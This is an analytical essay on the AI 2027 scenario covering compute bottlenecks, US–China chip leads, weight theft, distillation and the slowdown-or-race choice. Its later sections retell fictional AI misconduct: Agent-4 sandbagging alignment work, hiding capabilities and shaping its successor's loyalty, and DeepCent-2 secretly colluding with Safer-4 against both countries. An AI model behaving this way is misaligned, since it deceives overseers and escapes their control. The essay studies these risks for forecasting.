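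The table applies this formula to a leader with two or five times its rival's chips. A σ of 0.5 represents a strong bottleneck and 2 a weak one, and both cases weight labor and compute equally. The middle column uses a σ of 1 and an exponent on labor of 0.466, which reproduces the authors' 25-fold estimate. In the rows with AI researchers, the rival already has a thousand times its human labor, and both sides split their chips the same way between researchers and experiments.

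| Research speed compared with the rival's | Strong bottleneck | Middle case | Weak bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips, 1,000 times the labor | 2.0 | 25 | 266 |
| Equal human staff, 2 times the chips | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Equal human staff, 5 times the chips | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Same AI model, 2 times the chips | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same AI model, 5 times the chips | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI model 4 times as productive, 2 times the chips | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
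| AI model 4 times as productive, 5 times the chips | 5.0 | 9.5 | 19 |

A fivefold chip lead makes the leader only about twice as fast when people do the research, but five times as fast when AIs do it. More chips then mean more researchers as well as more experiments, so doubling the chips doubles both inputs and therefore the output.

The strength of the compute bottleneck makes no difference when both sides have the same model. While people do the research, China would benefit if labor could easily replace compute, because it could use its many researchers in place of chips. Once AIs do the research, DeepCent can't make up for a chip shortage by adding AI workers, because they need chips too, and another 10,000 people would add less than 0.1% to a workforce of 15 million.

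A weak compute bottleneck makes China's position worse if its model is also behind. Better AI researchers then speed up research a great deal, so the leader gains from its model as well as its chips. Under a strong bottleneck, better AI researchers add almost nothing, because both sides already have more ideas than they can test. A weak bottleneck is best for China only if China has the better model.

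Two qualifications to these results favor China. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, so twice the total effort may yield less than twice the progress. If speed rises with effort to the power of 0.7, for example, a fivefold chip lead makes research only about three times as fast. They also allow for ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve, which helps China because, as the follower, it still has the easier discoveries ahead of it.

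People would also still matter for any work that AIs can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. Better algorithms make AI labor cheaper and shrink the share of tasks that need people. As long as that share is significant, a country with more good researchers has an advantage that chips can't easily replace. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which the paper acknowledges could hold back progress.

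Dean's budget suggests a tighter experiment bottleneck than the 25-fold estimate does. A company that wanted the fastest research would move chips between AI researchers and experiments until an extra chip sped up research equally in either use. If 6% for researchers and 35% for experiments is the best split, doubling the number of AI researchers would speed up research by only about 11%, and doubling the experiments by about 80%. In the middle column, doubling the labor speeds up research by 38%. Both labor figures can be right if returns to labor fall as labor becomes more plentiful. In that case, DeepCent's lack of experiments hurts it much more than its lack of AI researchers.

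### Do the story's multipliers fit its chips?

In August 2027, OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute, and its research-speed multiplier is 25 to DeepCent's 10. If both companies had the same AI, the production function implies that OpenBrain's multiplier would be about 1.4 to 1.5 times DeepCent's, because OpenBrain could run more copies of the AI. The scenario's ratio is 2.5, so most of the difference must come from OpenBrain having Agent-3 while DeepCent has an improved Agent-2.

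OpenBrain would also be faster without AI, by about 1.4 times in the middle case. Multiplying this by 2.5, the ratio of the two companies' AI multipliers, makes its research about 3.6 times as fast as DeepCent's. But the AI Futures Project puts DeepCent at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". With those multipliers, that could be true only if DeepCent would be 25% faster than OpenBrain without AI, despite having half the chips. DeepCent would need about three and a half times as many equally good human researchers. That's possible after Beijing has merged the country's AI companies, but the AI Futures Project more likely compared only the multipliers, which would put DeepCent at 40% of OpenBrain's pace, and rounded up. Counting gains from compute as well doesn't explain the difference. If those gains would be half of OpenBrain's progress without AI, and come equally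 fast in both countries, DeepCent's overall pace is still only about 30% of OpenBrain's.

The difference in pace hardly affects the two-month lag. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 3 in February, when China steals Agent-2, to 25 in August, doubling about every two months. If DeepCent starts level in February and then progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, it is 1.6 months behind by August. At 28% of the pace, it is 2.8 months behind. When research is accelerating this fast, most of the leader's progress is very recent, so even a much slower follower is only a few months behind. But at a multiplier of 25, two months of OpenBrain's work equal about four years of research without AI.

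In February 2028 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, which alone would make OpenBrain a third faster. By then OpenBrain also has the other American companies' chips, giving it five times DeepCent's compute. The middle case multiplies the speed ratio by 2.4 to account for this larger chip supply, making OpenBrain about three times as fast.

That is less than the fivefold difference one would expect if both companies had equally good AI, so DeepCent must be getting more research out of each chip. This fits the plot, in which OpenBrain, unlike DeepCent, has restricted itself to AIs whose reasoning people can read. The restriction slows OpenBrain's research, but the merger gives it enough chips to still be faster than DeepCent.

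### How easily labor can replace compute

The strongest claims for automated research concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought analyzed the idea in a 2025 report. The AI Futures Project calls the extreme version "strikingly plausible".

Whether it happens depends partly on whether better software produces new research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Researchers measure this with a number called r, which is unrelated to the r in the formula above. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates after full automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. But the data are from years when companies were adding compute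 as well as researchers, so they don't show what would happen if only the number of researchers grew. The review describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the bottleneck directly, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

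They estimated σ at 2.58 by this method, meaning that labor can easily replace compute. Their second version assumes that research depends on the number of experiments run near the size of the best current models. Those experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though each operation costs less. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

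The first result would allow a software intelligence explosion if returns to research are high enough, while the second would all but rule one out. Neither is a good basis for a forecast, because the companies didn't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version is especially unreliable because this assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is what that version is supposed to study.

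How much the US chip lead matters in the race with China depends largely on how large experiments have to be. DeepCent can run many small trials on scattered clusters, if those are enough to find good methods. But if important methods show their value only at the largest scale, DeepCent may be unable to discover or even use them. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks that, for this reason, algorithmic progress could be much slower without growth in training compute.

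The AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025. The new version combines coding labor and experiment compute in a production function like Whitfill and Wu's. It treats research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, separately. Better taste helps a company learn more from the same compute, so the compute bottleneck is less severe for an AI that chooses experiments well than for one that only writes code quickly. The new model also includes a smaller research speedup from AI before coding is fully automated, which is one reason the project's forecasts moved later.

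*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses current data to estimate how close AI self-improvement is to sustaining itself. It calculates that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its measure of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or training compute. It estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this effect has been growing.

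These figures also suggest roughly how much China's weaker models slow its research. In September, OpenAI's best model was about 10 points above Kimi K3. Before counting any difference in chips, a company using the better model would be about 2.4 times as productive in research at 9% per point, and four times as productive at 15%. The gap would be smaller for Chinese companies whose researchers use American models. Compounding a rough average over 10 points also makes any error in it much larger.

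### Evidence that the loop has begun

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems and studies their risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

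According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this assessment.

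*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR's doubling compares one period with an earlier one and includes gains from compute, so it isn't a progress multiplier. If, as *AI 2027* assumes, half of earlier progress came from compute and that half hasn't sped up, algorithmic progress must have tripled for overall progress to double. Without AI's 80% share of that acceleration, algorithmic progress would still have been 1.4 times as fast as before. The multiplier is the ratio of progress with AI to progress without it, which is 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, and by January 2027 it is 2 with the latest Agent-1 and 3 with Agent-2. By this measure, Anthropic was roughly on the scenario's schedule.

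The share of the acceleration that came from AI also matters for the bottleneck dispute. Davidson argues that added labor has already made research about twice as fast without running into a compute limit, and that this rules out the strongest bottlenecks. In the strong case in the table above, added labor can at most double research speed, so a multiplier of 2.1 would already be at that ceiling. Davidson still finds it plausible that a compute shortage will slow research later.

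Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. As AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45, close to the middle case in the table. On this view, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, so the multiplier would be below 1.5 and the strong bottleneck would still be possible.

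METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments. That argument is persuasive as economics, though it relies on Anthropic's incentives. Figures for Anthropic's experiment compute over the same period would be much better evidence.

If he is right, Chinese companies will find the acceleration harder to copy, because they could give their researchers equally good coding agents and still lack the chips to test what the agents produce. METR studied one American company, so its assessment can't show whether this is already happening in China. It also doesn't show how much of its speed Anthropic would keep with half the chips, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, where AI does best.

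## Stolen weights, copied outputs and sabotage

Stealing a rival's model immediately gives a company automated researchers as good as the rival's, but the company still has only its own chips to run them and test their ideas. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain by stealing its model in February 2027, but is two months behind again by August.

### The theft of Agent-2

By mid-2026 in the scenario, Chinese intelligence has long been collecting algorithmic ideas from OpenBrain. The weights are harder to steal because they fill a file of several terabytes on a well-guarded server. Chinese planners think they can steal them, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They could take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's security becoming too good to breach.

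In AI 2027, China holds off on stealing OpenBrain's models until the company has Agent-2. By January 2027, Agent-2 is speeding up OpenBrain's research far more than the first version of Agent-1 did. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house, and about 200 of its researchers and 50 officials know what it can do, as do China's spies in the company. In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government. The President decides against nationalizing the company but adds security requirements to its defense contract. China's leaders order the theft before these changes can help. An AI monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, but China still gets the weights.

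### How long a theft helps

Suppose a follower steals the leader's model, and the leader does research s times as fast as the follower when both have the same AI. The follower then needs s months to repeat each month of the leader's progress. After T months it has reached the point where the leader was T/s months after the theft, so

lag = T × (1 − 1/s)

This is true even if research is accelerating, because the follower goes through the same acceleration more slowly. The formula assumes that the chip ratio stays constant and that the follower learns nothing more from the leader.

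If AIs do the research, s equals the chip ratio. If human staffs of equal size do it, s is 1.4 for a twofold chip gap and 2.4 for a fivefold gap under the middle-case production function.

| | Leader has 2 times the chips | Leader has 5 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lag before the theft | 6 months | 6 months |
| Lag just after the theft | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 6 months later, if people do the research | 1.7 months | 3.5 months |
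| Lag 6 months later, if AIs do the research | 3 months | 4.8 months |
| Time until the lag is 6 months again, if AIs do the research | 12 months | 7.5 months |

OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's chips, and AIs take over most of its research between February and August. In the example, DeepCent is therefore 1.7 to 3 months behind by August, a range that includes the scenario's figure of two months. If OpenBrain had five times DeepCent's chips, DeepCent would already have lost more than half of what it gained.

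The example also suggests that China was right to wait. If people were doing most of the research, a theft in July 2026 would have left DeepCent 3.7 months behind by August 2027, compared with 1.7 months after a theft in February 2027. If DeepCent would otherwise have stayed six months behind, waiting raised the benefit of the theft from 2.3 months to 4.3. Waiting was worth the risk unless it cut the chance of success by almost half.

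### Security levels

The scenario allows China only one theft, which is plausible only if OpenBrain's security improves quickly afterwards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company can keep out. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, counts a level as reached when a company has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing its best weights within two months.

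| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | When OpenBrain reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Before the story starts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | By early 2026 |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | $1 million | Mid-2026 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by state agencies | $10 million | About May 2027 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | End of 2027 |

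OpenBrain is at SL3 when China steals Agent-2, so its defenses can't be expected to stop a state. After the theft, it closes many of its data centers' fast outside connections. Copying Agent-3's roughly 10-terabyte file would then take more than three months, and US intelligence agencies are confident that they would detect a larger operation in advance. But this protection weakens as better algorithms shrink the models. Dean expects the file to be half as large by December 2027.

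In August some Chinese officials want to attempt a second theft. It would be difficult and would gain DeepCent only two months, but OpenBrain's research is so fast by then that even two months of it would be very valuable, so China would have a strong reason to try.

The scenario may also be too optimistic about detection. About ten participants at a January 2025 workshop gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month, and a 33% chance that, once it knew, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. Dean adjusted for the scenario's faster AI progress and assumed that the government finds out within a month and that SL5 takes about a year. If OpenBrain didn't notice the theft, it would have no reason to close those connections, and China could return to steal Agent-3.

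Public estimates of real companies' security are mostly too old to describe 2026. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, largely because he assumed that about 1,000 of their employees could work with the weights, and he thought Google might be at SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most companies at SL2 to SL3, and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Dean forecast that the leading American company would be at SL3 by the end of 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company has reached that level, since companies have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses. At another workshop, in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American model before 2030.

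### Leaked ideas

An algorithmic idea is much easier to steal than a model. RAND, which extended its framework to cover such ideas, points out that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, while a company can keep its weights in a few secure places. Dean estimates that a month's most valuable ideas would fit in about 10 kilobytes of text, and he counts the loss of one kilobyte as a serious leak. He says one kilobyte is about a million times less data than a thief would need to take to steal the weights, but he puts the weights at 2 terabytes, which is two billion times more than a kilobyte.

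Dean therefore rates OpenBrain's protection of its ideas separately, usually a level below its protection of weights. At the end of 2026, about 2,000 employees know enough to reveal important ideas, and he assumes that 1% of them are spies or under coercion. For 2024 he assumed 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. By August 2027 OpenBrain has cut the number of people with access to 200, and one spy remains among them. Estimates from the January workshop support this. Participants gave a 51% chance that a carefully chosen group of 200 American researchers would include at least one spy, and a 32% chance for a Chinese group.

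Before wiretaps expose that one spy in August, Beijing receives the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. This reduces DeepCent's lag a good deal because the company doesn't have to rediscover everything OpenBrain learned after the theft, although it still has to train its own models on fewer chips. In the race ending, its lag has grown to three months by November.

### Distillation claims in 2026

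A company can distill a rival's model without a break-in by collecting the model's answers through ordinary customer accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that AI developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors using fraudulent accounts to copy its model Claude, which it doesn't offer in China.

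Anthropic's accusations grew in scale during the year. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, using more than 25,000 accounts. By September it was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added.

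The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development and alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

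At least one part of the advisory is wrong or badly worded. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of those models. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but even so, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. After the June accusation, Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder",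 as quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). These replies have some merit regarding the technique, but they don't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the September figures.

There is little independent evidence. Uren describes a large gray market where Chinese professors, students and programmers buy access to American models, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. Resellers split one account among many customers, and some sell records of the conversations to Chinese AI developers. These sales make it very plausible that Chinese companies train on Claude's answers. But account sharing makes individual accusations harder to check, because heavy use of an account could come from a reseller's customers. Anthropic's September figures peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a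 day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A shared account or a program could produce that many, but one person typing could not.

It may eventually be possible to test the models themselves for copying. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small models on a "teacher" model's reasoning and others only on correct answers. They measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and compared its score with those of both groups. Their test identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level. But the teacher had only 7 billion parameters and the suspects 3 billion, so this is far from showing whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude.

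It is even less clear how much distillation helps. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's overall role in China's AI sector. At a thousand tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would be about 150 billion tokens. That is small compared with the trillions used in a large model's initial training, but plenty for the later stages, which teach a model to reason and use tools.

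Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off both distillation and Chinese access to restricted American chips. Anthropic would benefit commercially from this policy, but the estimate is reasonable, since it is close to the 12 to 23 months that the simple lag formula gives for a tenfold compute gap. The company also points out that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would make it less useful.

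Stopping distillation will be difficult. Uren expects the gray market to adapt to anything short of a ban that also shuts out legitimate customers. He thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising. But the Trump administration held off on blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

American companies can prevent distillation of a model by not releasing it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 in-house and gives the public only a weaker version of Agent-3. Chinese companies could train their own models on that version's answers, but they would have to steal the AI that does OpenBrain's research. Distillation has probably helped China stay close so far, but it would help much less if companies kept their best models secret.

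### Sabotage

The President responds to the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then 40% of China's AI compute is in the CDZ, which has cut its outside connections and separated its teams from one another.

Later attacks work better because OpenBrain's AIs become much better hackers than DeepCent's. Dean measures sabotage by how much it lowers the rival's AI R&D progress multiplier. In the race ending, the United States slows DeepCent by 10% in August 2027 and 40% in December, while DeepCent never slows OpenBrain by more than 5%.

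He bases this partly on the January workshop. Its participants thought that to extend its lead by a month within three months, the United States would need AIs that could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as those China's AIs could handle. OpenBrain's advantage by this measure is fourfold in August and fiftyfold in December. The estimate comes from about ten people imagining a kind of conflict that has never happened, so the percentages are little more than guesses.

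In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker AI, and sabotage slows DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% by February. These figures include the effect of DeepCent's own precautions, such as repeatedly checking its training data for tampering, which slow it down even when no attack comes.

When AIs do the research, a 25% slowdown is equivalent to losing a quarter of the chips. In the theft example, it would increase the follower's lag after six months from 3 months to 3.8 if the leader has twice as many chips, but only from 4.8 to 5.1 if it has five times as many. Sabotage therefore adds most to the lead when the two sides have similar amounts of compute.

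Real AI systems are already useful for this kind of work. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to find and exploit bugs. Dean tentatively expects defense to prevail during 2028, as both sides' AIs run out of weaknesses to find.

Pooling chips makes them easier to defend. China has one main site to isolate and can move its researchers there, so Dean expects it to reach SL5 for its weights a few months before the United States. OpenBrain can't simply disconnect its data centers, because they are spread across the United States and must keep exchanging weights while they train a model.

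But the CDZ is also a single point of failure. One successful attack there could stop most of DeepCent's work, so the company adds internal checks and failsafes that slow the work further. The site also needs electricity and new chips from outside, however well it protects its network. In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon to plan military strikes on Chinese data centers. Some other scenarios treat the threat of such strikes as a deterrent.

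The failed retaliation depends on China having pooled its chips by early 2027. There was no public sign of such a project by late 2026, and Dean thought Chinese companies had little reason to invest in security while they were publishing their models. If the United States retaliated against the Chinese AI industry as it is now, it would face many separate data centers. Most would probably be much easier to break into than the CDZ, but disabling any one of them would do much less damage.

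## How the size of the lead decides between slowing down and racing

A lead gives a company time for safety work before a rival catches up. In *AI 2027*, the committee running OpenBrain must decide in October 2027 whether its two-month lead is long enough for that work. The committee votes 6–4 to race in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the endings differ by two members' votes.

### The arguments in October 2027

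The evidence against Agent-4 comes from tests of its alignment, or whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment research, which suggests that unaltered copies may be deliberately doing it badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. But these probes often give false alarms, and each result has a possible innocent explanation.

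A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by setting up the Oversight Committee.

The worried researchers ask for all internal use of Agent-4 to stop. They want to go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a model that is less capable but easier to understand. They argue that years of progress now happen in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. They don't mention China, but their plan needs time that only a lead over China can provide.

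Opponents of a slowdown reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They think OpenBrain could slow down and stay ahead only if the government attacked Chinese data centers or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme to them. The chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

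The lead also affects what the committee does with inconclusive evidence. If OpenBrain were a year ahead, such evidence would be a good reason to run more tests. But OpenBrain is only two months ahead, and more tests might use up the whole lead, so the committee treats the same evidence as a reason to carry on.

If the members think an AI takeover and a Chinese victory would be equally bad, they should slow down when continuing is more likely to cause a takeover than slowing is to cause a Chinese victory. A longer lead makes slowing safer, but it doesn't make Agent-4 more trustworthy.

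The comparison also depends on what would happen if China won. DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings, so the Chinese government might lose control too. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a commenter replies to a critic who thinks the race story draws attention away from safety. The commenter argues that whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters more than who builds it, and that DeepCent would probably build a misaligned AI even without American competitors.

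### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a leader is two months ahead and does research at 20 times its normal pace, meaning its pace without AI. Its lead is worth 40 months of normal progress. If the leader stops completely, a follower catches up in four months at 10 times the normal pace, or in two months at 20 times.

More generally, let L be the lead in months and s the leader's research speed before slowing, divided by the follower's. If the leader continues at a fraction f of its earlier speed, the follower catches up after

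T = L × s ÷ (1 − f × s)

If f × s is 1 or more, the follower never catches up. When AIs do the research and both sides' AIs are equally good, s is roughly the chip ratio. The table shows the result for a two-month lead.

| Leader's speed after slowing | Equal chips | Leader has 2 times the chips | Leader has 5 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 2 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| One-tenth | 2.2 months | 5 months | 20 months |
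| One-quarter | 2.7 months | 8 months | never |
| One-half | 4 months | never | never |

The table understates the value of chips because it assumes the same two-month lead for every leader. A company with five times its rival's chips would probably already have a longer lead. Sabotage would add more time, since cutting the follower's speed by a quarter turns four months into more than five, but theft could end the allowance immediately.

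A company that slows down before AIs do most of its research may get more time. Trends in test scores in mid-2026 suggested that China would match an April American model after about 9 to 11 months, more than twice the committee's four months. But a company that slows this early has weaker AIs to help with safety research, and probably less evidence that it needs to slow down.

### The slowdown ending

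As a cautious first step, the committee lets Agent-4 keep working but locks the memory its copies share, so they have to message each other in English. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, quintupling its alignment expertise. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research, and the copies contradict one another. It turns out Agent-4 had learned how to interpret AI models and was hiding this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself.

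This is enough evidence for OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The early restrictions set OpenBrain back much less than a full stop would, and they settle the question that divided the committee. A company with a short lead could therefore start with measures like these before deciding whether to give up its best model.

OpenBrain's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. According to the formula, DeepCent would have needed about nine months to catch up if OpenBrain had simply slowed to 20/70 of its earlier pace, but in the story the lead is gone by December.

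The formula is too generous because it leaves out OpenBrain's own setback from switching models. If OpenBrain's research multiplier grew steadily between the scenario's figures for February and August, it first reached 20 around mid-July. Switching to Safer-1 in late October returns the multiplier to that level, which sets OpenBrain back more than three months, longer than its lead. A company loses much less time in a pause if it can keep its best model than if it has to start again from an older one.

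In November the President persuades the heads of five trailing American companies to accept a merger in return for a place in the new project. By December DeepCent has an AI about as good as OpenBrain's but only a fifth of the chips.

In January OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so slowing down has set OpenBrain back about three months. DeepCent suspects its AI is misaligned too, but it can't stop to check without falling further behind. Chinese leaders choose an alignment method that seems to take little time and few resources. It fails, and by February OpenBrain is ahead again.

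This lead is still too small for a second slowdown. When OpenBrain builds the superintelligent Safer-4 in April 2028, some alignment researchers beg for more time to check it, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The researchers were right about Safer-4's predecessors, but they were lucky with Safer-4 because AIs wrote most of the tests they relied on.

The story ends with a settlement between the AIs. In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Under a public treaty, both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which also enforces the secret deal. In 2030 DeepCent-2 helps overthrow the Chinese government.

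The AI Futures Project says this ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. Those assumptions matter as much as the chips, because OpenBrain takes about three months to find a training method that works. If the search had lasted until June, DeepCent would already have had an AI that was superhuman at everything.

### The race ending

When the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 is still misaligned but more careful. It designs Agent-5 to protect its interests, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November.

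By then DeepCent is three months behind instead of two. China's leader is frightened by both American power and evidence that the AIs are misaligned, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

By the formula, OpenBrain could now stop completely for six months before DeepCent caught up, compared with four in October. Its leaders don't use any of that time. According to the scenario, people probably have no plausible chance of keeping control after December. DeepCent's next AI is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond any person by the middle of the year. The American advantage doesn't help Americans, because the two AIs cooperate against both countries.

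Both endings start with the same lead and the same chips, so the lead makes a slowdown possible but does not cause it. In the slowdown ending, the merger restores the American lead, and the White House had planned for it in August, before the committee existed. Opponents of slowing down say that only attacks or a treaty could protect the lead. They leave out the merger, which is a third option the government already has and the best reply to their argument.

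### What happens with different chip shares

The next table estimates the lead in October 2027 for different DeepCent shares of world compute, keeping OpenBrain's share at 20% before the merger and 50% after it. The estimates assume that the two companies have equally good AI just after the theft in February 2027, and they use the middle-case relationship between chips and research speed for equal human staffs. With the scenario's own shares, this method gives a lead of 2.5 months, close to the two months in the story.

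| DeepCent's share of world compute | OpenBrain's chip advantage | Lead in October 2027 | Time DeepCent needs to match October's Agent-4 | Chip advantage after merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 times | 4 months | 17 months | 10 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 2.5 months | 5 months | 5 times |
| 20% | none | none | none | 2.5 times |

OpenBrain needs three months to build an aligned model as good as October's Agent-4, and it has the merged chips for about two of those months. With only its own chips, those two months of work would take about five, so the whole project would take six months.

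If DeepCent has 5% of world compute, or China has 10% but pools only half of it, OpenBrain can finish in time without a merger. It would have time to discard Agent-4, fail at its first attempt to replace it, and try again.

At 10%, the merger decides who is ahead. OpenBrain finishes about two months before DeepCent reaches the same level if the merger happens, and about a month after DeepCent if it doesn't. The one-month estimate may be too favorable to OpenBrain, because in the story DeepCent's multiplier of 150 in February is already twice that of October's Agent-4. DeepCent probably passed Agent-4's level around the end of 2027, which would put OpenBrain three or four months behind if the merger failed.

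At 20%, slowing down would put OpenBrain behind DeepCent from October until about March 2028 even if the merger succeeded, and for longer if DeepCent's better AI made each of its chips more productive. That would be extremely risky, since superintelligence arrives in April. A negotiated pause would look much better to both American factions in this case than it does in the story.

### Could America slow down without losing?

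Some readers have calculated that the United States couldn't keep its lead if it slowed down. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates the race after a Chinese invasion destroys Taiwan's chip industry. The flow of new chips to American AI companies falls 12- to 18-fold, and China still steals Agent-2. If research speed depends on the square root of compute, the United States leads by three months after an invasion in March 2026 and by eight months after one in November 2026. The simulation's author considers a slowdown highly unlikely or impossible with a three-month lead and risky with an eight-month lead.

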